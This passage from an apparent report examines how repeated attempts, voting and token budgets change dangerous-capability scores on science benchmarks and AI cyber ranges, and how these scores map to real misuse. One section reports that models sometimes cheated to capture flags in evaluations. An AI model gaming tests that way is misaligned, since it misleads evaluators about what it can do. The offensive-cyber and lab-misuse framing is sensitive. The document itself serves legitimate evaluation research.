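| GPT-4.1 mini, asked to reason step by step | 55.0% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

The gains are small at every level of accuracy in the table. The prompts varied from person to person, so the differences between the GPT-4.1 models may mean little. The same people also collected answers to AIME problems, where the model has to produce a number, and the same calculation gives larger gains there, of 4.4 to 6.7 points. Voting seems to help less when the model chooses from a short list of plausible options, although some of the difference may be because AIME was also harder for these models.

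Zhang and colleagues also investigated why wrong votes agree. For each question, they used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it chose each wrong option. They then simulated votes in which each attempt was drawn independently at those rates, and compared the results with the runs they had set aside. On GPQA Diamond, the simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement in wrong votes by the GPT-4.1 models. For five newer open models, which they ran themselves with one fixed prompt, it reproduced essentially all of it. A stable preference for a particular wrong option is therefore enough to explain most of the agreement on these questions.

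### Does agreement mean that an answer is right?

Voting would raise accuracy more if evaluators could tell in advance which questions it would improve and vote only on those. Bahuguna calculated that if a rule always picked the best number of attempts for each question, it would score 48.6% with Qwen and 44.0% with Llama, well above a vote on every question. Some of that gain is luck, because the same attempts are used both to pick the number and to score the rule. After allowing for this, Bahuguna estimates that the rule could add 10 to 12 points to Qwen's single-attempt accuracy and 11 to 14 to Llama's.

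Agreement among the attempts is the obvious signal to use. The next table shows how often the most common answer was correct, grouped by the share of attempts that gave it.

| Share giving the most common answer | Qwen2.5-7B: correct | Llama-3-8B: correct |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 33.9% | 30.4% |
| 50% to 75% | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| 75% or more | 52.5% | 28.6% |

Even when at least three-quarters of Qwen's attempts agreed, the answer was right only about half the time. For Llama, strong agreement was no indication that the answer was right, though it occurred on only 35 questions. Bahuguna tried a rule that accepted the most common of eight answers if at least six attempts agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64. It was about as accurate as always voting over 64 and used roughly a third fewer attempts.

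Bahuguna next tested Qwen's confidence in its answers. When Qwen writes the letter of its chosen option, it assigns a probability to every letter. In attempts that disagreed with the most common answer, it typically favored its chosen letter over the next most likely one by odds of more than 700 million to one. Qwen seems to settle on an answer during its reasoning, before it writes the letter, so its confidence looks equally high whether or not an attempt matches the most common answer. Across the whole benchmark, confidence was slightly higher in correct attempts than in wrong ones, but Bahuguna found no such difference among attempts at the same question, which are the ones a vote compares. This may be why Althoubi found no benefit in weighting votes by confidence.

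The confidence result comes from one model and has not been peer reviewed. Bahuguna added the analysis of answer letters after a workshop on efficient reasoning accepted the first version of the paper, which included the accuracy figures and the results on agreement. Bahuguna has since withdrawn that version's explanation for why agreement fails and now treats the cause as an open question.

### Repeated runs by stronger agents

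Agreement was more informative when the models were better at the task. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave agents built on four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge test whose answers depend on facts from more than one passage. For each question, the agents could search and read any of ten passages, two of which were relevant. Mehta ran every agent ten times on each question, then repeatedly drew three of the ten runs to see how a three-way vote would perform.

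| Model | One run | Vote of three | Accuracy when all three agreed | Share of questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Majority voting raised accuracy by 0.1 to 2 points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it by 6 to 14 points for three of the models, but by little more than 1 point for Gemini. Mehta attributes the small gain from voting to wrong early steps, such as a search for the wrong subject, which can lead an agent to the same wrong answer each time. Claude took a consistent route on 61% of the questions it got wrong, while Llama, which gained the most from voting, did so on 25%.

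Accuracy is higher in the fourth column mainly because requiring agreement left out the harder questions, not because the agents could do more. GPT-5 was right on 88.1% of the questions it answered, but it answered only 55.2% of the full set. It therefore gave correct answers to 49% of all the questions, compared with 80% for a single run. Reporting 88% as the model's score on a dangerous-capability test would overstate what the model knows, although a user might well value agreement as a sign that an answer is reliable.

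Question difficulty also explains much of the link between consistency and correctness. When Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude. Grading errors also affect the results. On the hardest questions, about 30% of the consistent answers that the automatic grader marked wrong were correct but written slightly differently, such as with "and" in place of an ampersand.

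These results are hard to reconcile with the 20-point gains on LAB-Bench, since both studies used agents with tools. The difference in the number of votes, three versus 32, probably explains little of the gap, because FutureHouse found that most of the gain came within four votes. More likely, FutureHouse's gains included the benefit of discarding failed runs, and its small agent may have been less reliable to begin with. The studies also used different questions, and none of Mehta's were about biology or chemistry.

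### Questions that a model consistently gets wrong

SecureBio's test of ChatGPT agent helps show which questions a vote can affect. SecureBio chose 15 hard questions from VCT, which o3 had answered correctly in at most three of ten runs, and 10 control questions that o3 always got right. At least one human expert had answered each question correctly. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3, answering the control questions and failing the hard ones.

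Voting can't improve the score on a question that the model always gets right. On hard questions, it could help only if the wrong answers differed from run to run. If one run in ten is correct, the correct answer can at best tie, and only if all nine wrong answers are different. If three are correct, the correct answer wins outright as long as no wrong answer appears more than twice. Wrong answers can vary this much on a select-all test such as VCT, unless one mistaken belief leads the model to the same wrong selection each time.

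ChatGPT agent's chance of answering each hard question correctly was probably well below 30%. With a 30% chance and one attempt per question, it would miss all 15 only about 0.5% of the time. With a 5% chance, it would miss them all nearly half the time, and the correct answer would almost never win a vote.

More work within each attempt did help on a different test. World-Class Biology is a very difficult question set that SecureBio built with experienced biologists. SecureBio picked ten of its questions that require a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. ChatGPT agent, which can search and read at length, answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 correct answers over ten runs. Ten questions are too few for a precise comparison. On two other sets, ChatGPT agent's scores fell below o3's after it appeared to change partway through the testing and began to answer after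 about 15 seconds of reasoning, without its usual long series of searches.

Majority voting on VCT may help less than asking several colleagues in a laboratory, because a model's attempts all draw on the same training, while colleagues bring different experience. SecureBio also believes that leading models already have much of the benefit of consulting several experts. The answer key for each question represents the agreement of a few virologists, and SecureBio thinks models do well because their training data contains so much of what experts collectively know. It calls this "the wisdom of the crowd".

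SecureBio also noticed a few questions on which AI models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer. Under majority voting, these would be marked wrong even if the models were right. As models improve, such questions will make up a larger share of their remaining errors, and more attempts won't show whether the models or the experts are correct.

### Has longer reasoning replaced the gain from voting?

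Majority voting became known for improving the accuracy of models that wrote only a short explanation before answering. Mehta puts the gains in that early work at 5 to 17 points. Newer models may reason for thousands of words, and can try different approaches and correct their own mistakes along the way. Voting also compares several lines of reasoning, so it may add less when a single answer already draws on more than one.

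Recent evidence is consistent with this. Wallace and colleagues found no benefit from voting on the tacit-knowledge test when they ran gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting. In Althoubi's tests, too, voting could change fewer answers when models used reasoning. Strong models also tend to repeat their errors. Bahuguna cites a study of financial questions on which GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were right about 90% of the time. In 60% of the errors, the models gave the same answer to at least 80% of the reworded versions of the question. The study reworded the questions instead of repeating the same prompt, but a model that makes the same mistake after rewording would probably also make it when the prompt is repeated.

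Long reasoning can't have replaced a large gain on multiple-choice science questions, though, because voting adds little there even for models without it. Voting raised the GPQA Diamond scores of the GPT-4.1 models and Bahuguna's two small models, which lack long reasoning, by only 0.6 to 4 points. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step did not reduce the gain either. The gain was 3.1 points with the instruction and 2.4 without, a difference that could easily be noise. Voting added more on mathematics and LAB-Bench, so long reasoning had more to replace there.

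Mehta's results don't settle whether long reasoning reduces the gain from voting. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gained half a point or less, while Llama 3.1 70B, an older model without long reasoning, gained two points. But the models differ in many other ways, and Mehta attributes the small gains to agents committing to a wrong path early, an explanation that doesn't depend on how long they reason.

A better test would give the same science questions to one model at several reasoning lengths and record every answer. Bahuguna tried to extend the GPQA study to three reasoning models through commercial services that charge for each token of output, but could not complete it for any of them. One model was not available through the service, and another produced no answers because it was still reasoning when it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. All three can be downloaded, so a researcher with suitable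 hardware could run the experiment without paying by the token.

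## What do repeated attempts reveal in cyber evaluations?

Evaluators have little need for majority voting in cybersecurity, because they can check whether an attack worked. In a capture-the-flag task, the hidden flag is normally too long to guess, so a correct one is good evidence that the model broke into the part of the system that held it. An attacker could recognize one success among many failures as easily as the evaluator does. Pass@k therefore avoids rewarding blind guessing, its main weakness on multiple-choice tests.

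Letting a model submit more than one answer within an attempt is fairly harmless when the answer is a long random string, because extra guesses add almost nothing to the score. On a four-option question, three submissions with feedback after each would raise a blind guesser's score from 25% to 75%. A pass@k score in cybersecurity still depends on how many times the evaluator ran the model and how much computation each attempt could use, and evaluators differ widely on both.

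### OpenAI's pass@12

For the release of ChatGPT agent in July 2025, OpenAI tested the model on more than 100 public capture-the-flag challenges at high-school, collegiate and professional level. It ran the model 16 times on each challenge and recorded pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". It then compared the score with the thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* and with its earlier models' scores.

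The quoted phrase leaves the calculation unclear. OpenAI may have applied the standard estimator to all 16 attempts, which gives a challenge with one success a score of 0.75. It may instead have picked the best 12 of the 16, in which case one success would earn full credit and the score would be pass@16. Or it may have run several sets of attempts, with different prompts or tools, and reported the set that scored highest. For a challenge that a model solves in 5% of attempts, the expected score is 46% under the first reading and 56% under the second. Under the third, it depends on how many sets OpenAI tried.

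With 12 attempts per challenge, ChatGPT agent performed about as well as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, slightly better on the collegiate challenges and slightly worse on the other two levels. OpenAI had made the challenge set harder since it released o3, and models scored roughly 30% to 50% lower on the new version, so it reran the older models instead of reusing their published scores. OpenAI also focused on results without web browsing, since a model with a browser could look up solutions to public challenges.

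OpenAI tested the same models on two cyber ranges under three conditions. In each condition, it ran 30 trials on the simulated online retailer and 16 on a smaller, easier network of two machines. The model received little more than the goal in the first condition, a rough plan as well in the second, and part of the code needed to solve the exercise in the third. OpenAI scored the first two conditions by pass@12 and the third by pass@1.

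OpenAI does not explain the switch, but it makes sense. Even a rare success matters when a model works unaided. Once the model has been given much of the solution, it is more useful to know how reliably it can finish. Pass@12 is a poor measure of that, because any model that succeeds on even a third of its attempts would score close to 100%.

No model solved either range unaided or with hints, while all three solved both with high accuracy when they had the solver code. The 30 failures on one range rule out a reliable capability, but not the occasional success that pass@12 is meant to detect. A model that succeeds in 9.5% of attempts would still fail 30 times in a row about once in 20 tests, and its true pass@12 would be 70%. For the range with 16 trials, the equivalent figures are a 17% success rate and a pass@12 of 89%.

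The intermediate milestones that OpenAI tracked on the retailer range are more informative. Unaided models found two of the servers but struggled to get further, so they were probably not close to finishing. Luck can affect milestones too. ChatGPT agent identified a username on the web server more often than the other models did, but OpenAI thinks it probably guessed the name instead of breaking into the server that held it.

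### AISI's 32-step network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports completed runs and average progress on its cyber ranges, not pass@k. Its main range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, doing so in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview, which AISI received after the first evaluation, completed the range in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in three of ten.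 The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial systems, which it did in three of ten attempts.

The completion rate estimates pass@1. Applying the standard pass@k estimator to AISI's counts gives the chance of at least one complete attack in k attempts.

| Attempts | April checkpoint (3 of 10) | Newer checkpoint (6 of 10) |
|---|---|---|
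| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 2 | 53% | 87% |
| 3 | 71% | 97% |
| 5 | 92% | 100% |

At five attempts, the two checkpoints look nearly the same. Their completion rates differ more, and an attacker using the newer checkpoint would need half as many attempts on average. But ten runs are too few to measure either rate well, and two equally capable checkpoints would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time. The newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower, which the April checkpoint could not complete, is further reason to think the improvement was real. AISI has since released optstop, which repeats a test until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

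The average number of steps counts partial progress, so it can distinguish between models that never finish. But it can describe a typical run poorly. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, but its three complete runs had 32 each, so the other seven averaged about 18. That is only slightly better than Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of the gap between the two models came from the three complete runs.

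The best run shows the furthest point a model has reached, but it depends on how many runs the evaluator made. In AISI's April chart, three older models had 15 runs each up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that. The best of 15 runs will usually get further than the best of five, even for the same model. Once one run has reached the end, the best run also cannot show further improvement, so it would not distinguish the April checkpoint from the newer one.

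All three figures depend on the token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write during a run. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, no model completed the range with a budget below 30 million. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million, every model would have had a completion rate of zero, however many attempts it made. The average number of steps completed would still have shown that some models got further than others.

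A budget of 100 million tokens may also be too small for some models. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, an AISI study (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026), examined five models on the range, with five runs each. Three were still making noticeable progress when they reached the token limit. The newer Mythos checkpoint leveled off at a high average, but short of full completion. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leveled off much lower, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability.

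In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported average progress over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens for two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5. AISI cautions that progress charts can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked the technical skill for the next step or couldn't sustain a long plan.

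The cost of an attempt varies widely between models. AISI puts a full run at about $85 for either Opus model, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, someone could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The extra attempts would be worthwhile if DeepSeek's failures were due to chance, but not if every attempt got stuck at the same step.

### Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

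Irregular, a company that tests the offensive cyber abilities of AI models, scores them by both average success and the number of tasks solved at least once. It has three sets of tests. In FrontierCyber, models pursue goals on real, current software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. CyScenarioBench consists of long, multi-stage attacks, and the Atomic Challenges are shorter tasks with a single objective.

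Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its percentages for CyScenarioBench and the Atomic Challenges are average success rates.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, all challenges | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
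| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

In the earlier assessment of Sol, Irregular describes its FrontierCyber figures as "best-harness success rates". A harness, or scaffold, is the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. Irregular reports the rate for whichever harness performed best, which is reasonable if an attacker would also look for the best tools. This raises the score, because the top harness often benefits from some luck. Irregular does not state how many harnesses it tried or how many times it ran each challenge.

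The missing run counts matter most for "solved at least once", which becomes easier to achieve with every additional run. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each run would fail all of 5 runs about a third of the time, but all of 20 runs only about 1% of the time. Without the number of runs, a reader can't tell whether an unsolved task was beyond the model or merely difficult.

The Atomic Challenges show that counting challenges solved at least once can be misleading. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) reports that Sol and the older GPT-5.5 each solved all 22 at least once. Astra, a newer model than Sol, solved only 20, but its average success rate was at least as high as Sol's in all three categories in the later comparison. Astra averaged 100% in two categories, so the two challenges it never solved must both have been in the third,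 evasion, which involves avoiding security and monitoring tools.

On CyScenarioBench, the two measures together show that Astra could solve a larger share of the scenarios than Sol and was more reliable on those it could solve. In its original assessment, Sol solved seven of 11 scenarios at least once and had an average success rate of 28%. Astra solved nine of ten and averaged 59%. Counting only the scenarios each model solved at least once, the averages rise to about 44% for Sol and 66% for Astra.

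Sol's results changed between the two assessments. It solved 19 of 197 FrontierCyber challenges (10%) in the first and 34 of 226 (15%) in the later comparison, while its Atomic averages fell by four to six points. Irregular compared Sol and Astra on the same version of FrontierCyber, so the change doesn't distort that comparison. But combining Sol's figures from one assessment with Astra's from the other would give a different estimate of the improvement.

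Irregular predicts the difficulty of each FrontierCyber challenge before testing, yet Sol did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges. The labels predicted Astra's results better, though Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. A threshold defined as "solves a Hard challenge" would therefore depend heavily on how well people can predict what a model will find hard.

### How success rises with a larger budget

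Evaluators can increase the computation allowed per attempt as well as the number of attempts. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular published a joint study of larger budgets. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, in each of which the model acts and receives the result. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that the success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. Around 8% of AISI's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

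Individual runs were not especially expensive. AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million limit, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on the easier challenges, about $20 on most hard ones, and nearly $100 on a few. Testing costs grow because evaluators need many tasks and several runs of each. According to the joint study, its samples were too small to estimate true success rates precisely.

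McFadyen and colleagues measured the same effect with ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. They used 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five runs per task and a limit of 50 million tokens per run. For all ten models, the success rate was still rising at the limit by at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. Newer models solved more tasks, more consistently and with fewer tokens.

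One evaluation counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two of five runs succeeded, to exclude lucky successes. This is much stricter than pass@5, which requires only one. A model that solves a task in 10% of its attempts has a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs, but only an 8% chance of succeeding at least twice. The rule is sensible for tracking general progress between models, but it may exclude too much in a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a single lucky success still captures the flag.

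Larger token budgets also change estimates of how long a task a model can handle. AISI's 80% time horizon is the task length, measured in human expert time, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For the leading models in *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased this horizon from roughly two hours to 14 hours. The larger budget helped newer models more than older ones, so the estimated trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

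Part of the reason is that longer tasks require more computation. AISI found this across 78 cyber tasks and 211 software-engineering tasks, even when it counted only the successful run that used the least computation on each task. A low token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A failed attempt on one of them may show only that the model ran out of tokens, and repeating it under the same limit would produce the same failure.

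### One long attempt or several short ones

A fixed token budget can go to one long attempt or be split among several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. TerminalBench, in which a model completes technical jobs through a computer's command line, was the closest to a hacking task. With 10 million tokens in total, one long attempt solved 65.7% of the tasks on average, while at least one of ten short attempts solved 72.0%. The short attempts began to do better at a total budget somewhere between 5 million and 10 million tokens. Below that, each was too short to make enough progress.

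Newer models generally gained less from splitting the token budget across several attempts. Opus 4.6 did better on TerminalBench with one long attempt, even at the full 10 million tokens. These models can recover from more of their mistakes during a long run, so starting over helps them less.

The Last Ones, a cyber range, is a more extreme case. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use the same total budget as one attempt of 100 million, but none of the ten would finish, since no model has completed the range with less than 30 million. The pass@10 score for these short attempts would therefore be zero. The newer Mythos checkpoint finished six of its ten full-length attempts, so that score would badly understate what the model could do with the same total budget.

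Evaluators also need a way to tell when a larger token budget stops being useful. Irregular suggests measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is very high when the budget is too small for most attempts to finish, falls as the budget grows, and then rises once the extra tokens mainly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. In the AISI and Irregular study, cost per success on difficult challenges followed this pattern.

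METR (2026), a research non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, draws a similar distinction in a note on metrics of model ability. If spending more barely changes a model's score, evaluators can report the score alone. If the score keeps rising with spending, they need a measure that accounts for spending.

### Cybench under a cost limit

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) applied a spending limit to a 39-task version of Cybench. They ran most models three times on each task, with up to three submissions per run, and averaged the results, which gives a pass@1 score. The table covers six of the models, with 117 runs each, at a limit of $2.10 per run unless otherwise noted.

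| Model | Success rate | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 7 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 5 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash, $0.80 limit | 76.1% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.8% | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.4% | 106 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0% | 117 |

DeepSeek's two results come from the same runs. Kassianik and colleagues recorded the cost at which the model solved each task, then counted only the successes within the lower limit. Their totals imply that the first $30 produced 89 successful runs, at about $0.34 each, and the next $18 produced another 12, at about $1.54 each. The higher limit made DeepSeek look much stronger, but the extra successes cost more than four times as much as the earlier ones.

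Refusals explain nearly all the failures of some of OpenAI's models. Sol succeeded in 11 of 117 runs (9.4%) and refused the other 106, so it never failed a task it tried. The same is true of GPT-5.5, with 110 successes and seven refusals. Terra had only one failure that was not a refusal. Sol may have refused the harder tasks, so its record on the rest does not prove that it could have solved them. Still, its 9.4% success rate reflects its safeguards much more than its ability. Repeated attempts would not correct for this if a model refuses the same tasks every time.

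A larger budget helped much less with defensive work. On exercises that involve investigating past attacks using security logs, doubling DeepSeek's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The model made more tool calls but found few additional answers. These exercises also penalize repeated guesses, because each wrong answer reveals a hint that reduces the points available for the question.

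### When every task is solved at least once

A test is saturated when models score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. Pass@k saturates before pass@1. For example, a model that solves each task in half its attempts has a pass@12 of 99.98%, while one that never fails has 100%. Their pass@1 scores are 50% and 100%. The difference in pass@1 is important for an attacker with only one chance at a target.

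The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that every current leading model has fully solved AISI's basic cyber tasks since at least February 2026. Average success still varied on the expert tasks, with Mythos Preview at 68.6%, GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview, but the difference was within the margin of error.

Pass@1 eventually saturates as well. AISI has six tasks that would take a human expert at least eight hours. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. AISI says that without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a time horizon. It therefore keeps the limit when it compares models over time, though it acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

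### When a flag does not prove the skill

A model may capture a flag without solving the task in the way the evaluation was meant to test. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had examined sometimes cheated in its cyber evaluations. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. No one had prompted the models to cheat. AISI does not take the behavior as evidence of deceptive intent, but warns that it could make models look more capable than they are.

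Pass@k magnifies this problem because one false success is enough to earn credit for a task. Suppose a model can't solve a task properly but finds a shortcut to the flag in 5% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5%, while its pass@12 is 46%. Not every attempt to cheat produces a flag, so evaluators can't use AISI's rates to correct a score directly. They have to read the record of a successful attempt to find out how the model got the flag, especially when it succeeded only once.

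AISI points out that a pass rate on its own may also understate what a model can do, because software bugs sometimes prevent the agent from solving a task. Extra attempts don't help if the same bug blocks all of them. AISI increasingly examines transcripts of its runs for this reason.

### Repeated attempts against a live target

Each attempt in an evaluation normally starts with a fresh copy of the target. Irregular, for example, begins every FrontierCyber run from the same configuration. A real network does not reset after a failed attack. The failure may trigger an alert, and the defenders can then block the attacker, change passwords or repair the weakness. Later attempts are then less likely to succeed.

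Even a moderate chance of detection makes a large difference. Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time, and each failure has a probability d of alerting defenders who then shut the attacker out. With no limit on the number of attempts, the probability of eventual success is

0.3 / (1 − 0.7(1 − d))

This comes to 68% if d is 20%, and 46% if d is 50%. Pass@10 for the same attack on fresh copies is 97%. The example still assumes that an undetected failure doesn't change the chance of success.

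That assumption can be wrong in either direction. An attacker may learn something from a failed attempt that makes the next one easier, whereas a model in an evaluation starts from nothing each time. Attempts may also all fail for the same reason. If 30% of networks have a weakness that the model always exploits, and the model always fails on the rest, one attempt on a randomly chosen network has a 30% chance of success, and ten attempts on that same network still have only a 30% chance of producing any success. The attacker would have a better chance by trying ten different networks.

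Pass@k is more realistic for work that an attacker can do in private. Someone looking for a flaw in a widely used program can test a copy on their own computer, where failures alert nobody and the program does not change between attempts. Much of FrontierCyber resembles this kind of work. The later stages of a network attack usually happen on someone else's machines, so failed attempts there carry more risk.

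AISI's ranges cover those later stages, but they have no active defenders or defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alert. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them, but says it can't be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. Irregular's results suggest that this distinction matters. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every network attack and vulnerability task in the Atomic Challenges but in only 52% of its evasion attempts, and Irregular found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. A 52% success rate gives a pass@12 of almost 100% if every task is equally hard, but being detected once could end a real attack. AISI plans to add monitoring and real-time incident response to future ranges, which would let it measure how often a model succeeds before defenders stop it.

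## Which score matches what a person misusing the model could achieve?

The score that fits a threat depends on how many attempts the person can make, whether they can check that an attempt has succeeded, and the consequences of a failed attempt. A pass@12 score fits an attacker who can try 12 times and recognize a success. Someone attacking a guarded network may get only one try, and someone following a model's laboratory advice may not discover for weeks that it was wrong.

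The closest published version of this argument is about cybersecurity. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that repeated attempts help an attacker who gets a clear signal of success, has a financial reason to keep spending, and can return the target to its starting state after a failure. The first condition corresponds to checking, and the last to the number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues' work on imperfect checkers adds the penalty for failure, which can be high enough that even one attempt is not worth making.

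### Checking, cost and the number of attempts

Pass@k describes what a person can achieve if they can recognize success, because every extra attempt helps them. Otherwise, they must settle on one answer, whether the first, the most common or the most convincing. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the conditions under which voting and best-of-n are sure to work with enough attempts. Voting requires the correct answer to be the model's most likely one, and best-of-n requires a perfect checker.

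Real checks are often imperfect. If a check sometimes rejects correct answers, the person only needs more attempts, but if it sometimes accepts wrong ones, their accuracy is limited however many attempts they make.

Money and time limit k, the number of attempts a person can make. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts. With $1,000 to spend and a cost of $10 per attempt, a person can make 100 attempts and has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If each attempt instead takes two months of work and the person has a year, they can make only 6 attempts and the chance is 26%.

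In a hacking task, each run of the model is usually also an attempt at the attack. In laboratory work, the two are separate. Asking the model takes a minute, while testing its answer may take weeks, so the person can collect many answers but test only a few.

Suppose an experiment fails, and the model names the true cause in 20% of its attempts, one wrong cause in 45% and another wrong cause in 35%. Pass@1 is 20%, pass@10 is 89%, and the majority-vote score tends to 0% as the number of attempts grows. Someone who asks 20 times will almost certainly have all three causes on a list. If they can run three experiments, they will find the right one. Someone who can run only one will probably test the most common answer and fail, so none of these scores describes both people.

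The table applies the test to four kinds of task.

| Task | Can the person check success? | Cost of a failure | Attempts available | Score that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a software flaw on a private copy | Yes, by running the attack | Computing time | Many | Pass@k, with k set by the budget |
| Attacking a live, monitored network | Yes | Possible detection | Few, perhaps one | Pass@1 |
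| Troubleshooting a laboratory procedure | Only by repeating the work | Materials, and days to months | Many answers, few experiments | Pass@1, majority vote or best-of-n; pass@k if k is small |
| Answering a factual question with nothing to check it against | No | Depends on what relies on the answer | Many answers, one choice | Majority vote alongside pass@1 |

### Software exploitation

Attackers can usually tell when they have succeeded, so the main question is how many times they can try. Wei and colleagues divide targets by whether they keep a record of earlier attempts. A login page that locks an account after several failures is "stateful", while a program that an attacker can study on their own computer is "non-stateful". In their formal description of an attack, the attacker can make up to k attempts on a non-stateful target but only one on a stateful target.

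A limit of one attempt is a simplification, because some failures on a live network may go unnoticed. Wei and colleagues expect an attacker with only one chance to improve the AI system beforehand on practice problems. The matching score is therefore the pass@1 of a well-prepared agent, which may be much higher than the pass@1 of the same model with basic tools.

One study measured how much an attacker could improve the performance of Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open model. Pass@k rose on all three sets of capture-the-flag tasks as k went from 1 to 10, but each extra attempt added less than the one before. The study also tested four other methods, including retraining the model on its own successes and letting it revise its instructions. Eight hours of computing on one high-end processor was enough to raise the success rate on an easier set of tasks by more than 40% relative to the baseline. Even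 at a high k, pass@k therefore doesn't reflect everything an attacker could do with a small computing budget.

For private work, it is better to base k on the attacker's budget than on convention. The earlier cyber evaluations that Wei and colleagues list used k values from 3 to 30. They note that ransomware alone brings in more than a billion dollars a year, so a serious criminal group could afford many more than 30 attempts. AISI paid $85 for a full run on its largest network, and at that price $10,000 would buy more than 100 runs.

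### Laboratory troubleshooting

A failed laboratory attempt can be expensive. For the release of ChatGPT agent, OpenAI asked seven experts in biosafety and biosecurity to spend three to five hours each with a version trained not to refuse. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 on a scale of 1 to 10. But they also found that it gave incorrect details, which they judged could reasonably set semi-experienced people back months and cost them thousands of dollars.

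A person who needs months to find out whether an answer works may not have time for all the tries that pass@k assumes. Suppose a model's advice is right 30% of the time, and each answer takes two months to test. Pass@10 is 97%, but ten tries could take 20 months. Within a year, the person could test six answers and would have an 88% chance of finding a correct one. If each test took only one night, ten tries would take less than two weeks, and pass@10 would be a reasonable estimate. Steps of the same procedure can differ in how long they take to test, so the appropriate k varies between them.

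In a long procedure, a mistake at one step may show up only in the final result. Suppose a person needs advice at ten points and the model is right 90% of the time at each. With one answer per point, the whole procedure is correct about 35% of the time. Pass@10 at each point is almost 100%, which suggests that the person would nearly always succeed. But if two answers look plausible at every point, the person faces 1,024 possible procedures and can tell whether one works only from its final result.

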